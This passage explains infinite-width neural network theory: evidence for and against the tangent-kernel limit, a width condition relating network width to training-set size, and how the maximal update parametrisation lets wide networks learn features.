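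These experiments are from 2020 and cover small images and modest architectures. They support the infinite-width limit for fully connected networks trained with small steps and no weight decay, but the limit failed when architecture and training choices let a network adapt to the data. Those conditions are closer to ordinary practice, since large steps and weight decay are common.

More recently, Wiederhold and colleagues obtained a more precise condition on width by combining the bound $D\sqrt{m/n}$ from the last section, for one hidden layer of width $n$ and $m$ inputs, with a known guarantee for prediction with the infinite-width kernel. Under that guarantee, the kernel's error on new data falls like $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ training examples. For a finite network to match that accuracy, its typical gap from the limit at each input should be no larger than $1/\sqrt m$. Their bound ensures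 this when the width is proportional to $m$. A narrower network may also be close enough, since the result is an upper bound, but nobody has proved that it is.

Whether an infinitely wide network can learn features depends on how its weights and step sizes are scaled. As Mosig García and colleagues note, Yang and Hu showed in 2021 that it cannot under the two usual scalings, including the one in which the tangent kernel stays constant. Under a different scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, the hidden features change by a fixed amount during training however wide the network is. The output weights start out smaller, so the initial output tends to zero as the width grows, and the Gaussian process no longer describes the untrained network.
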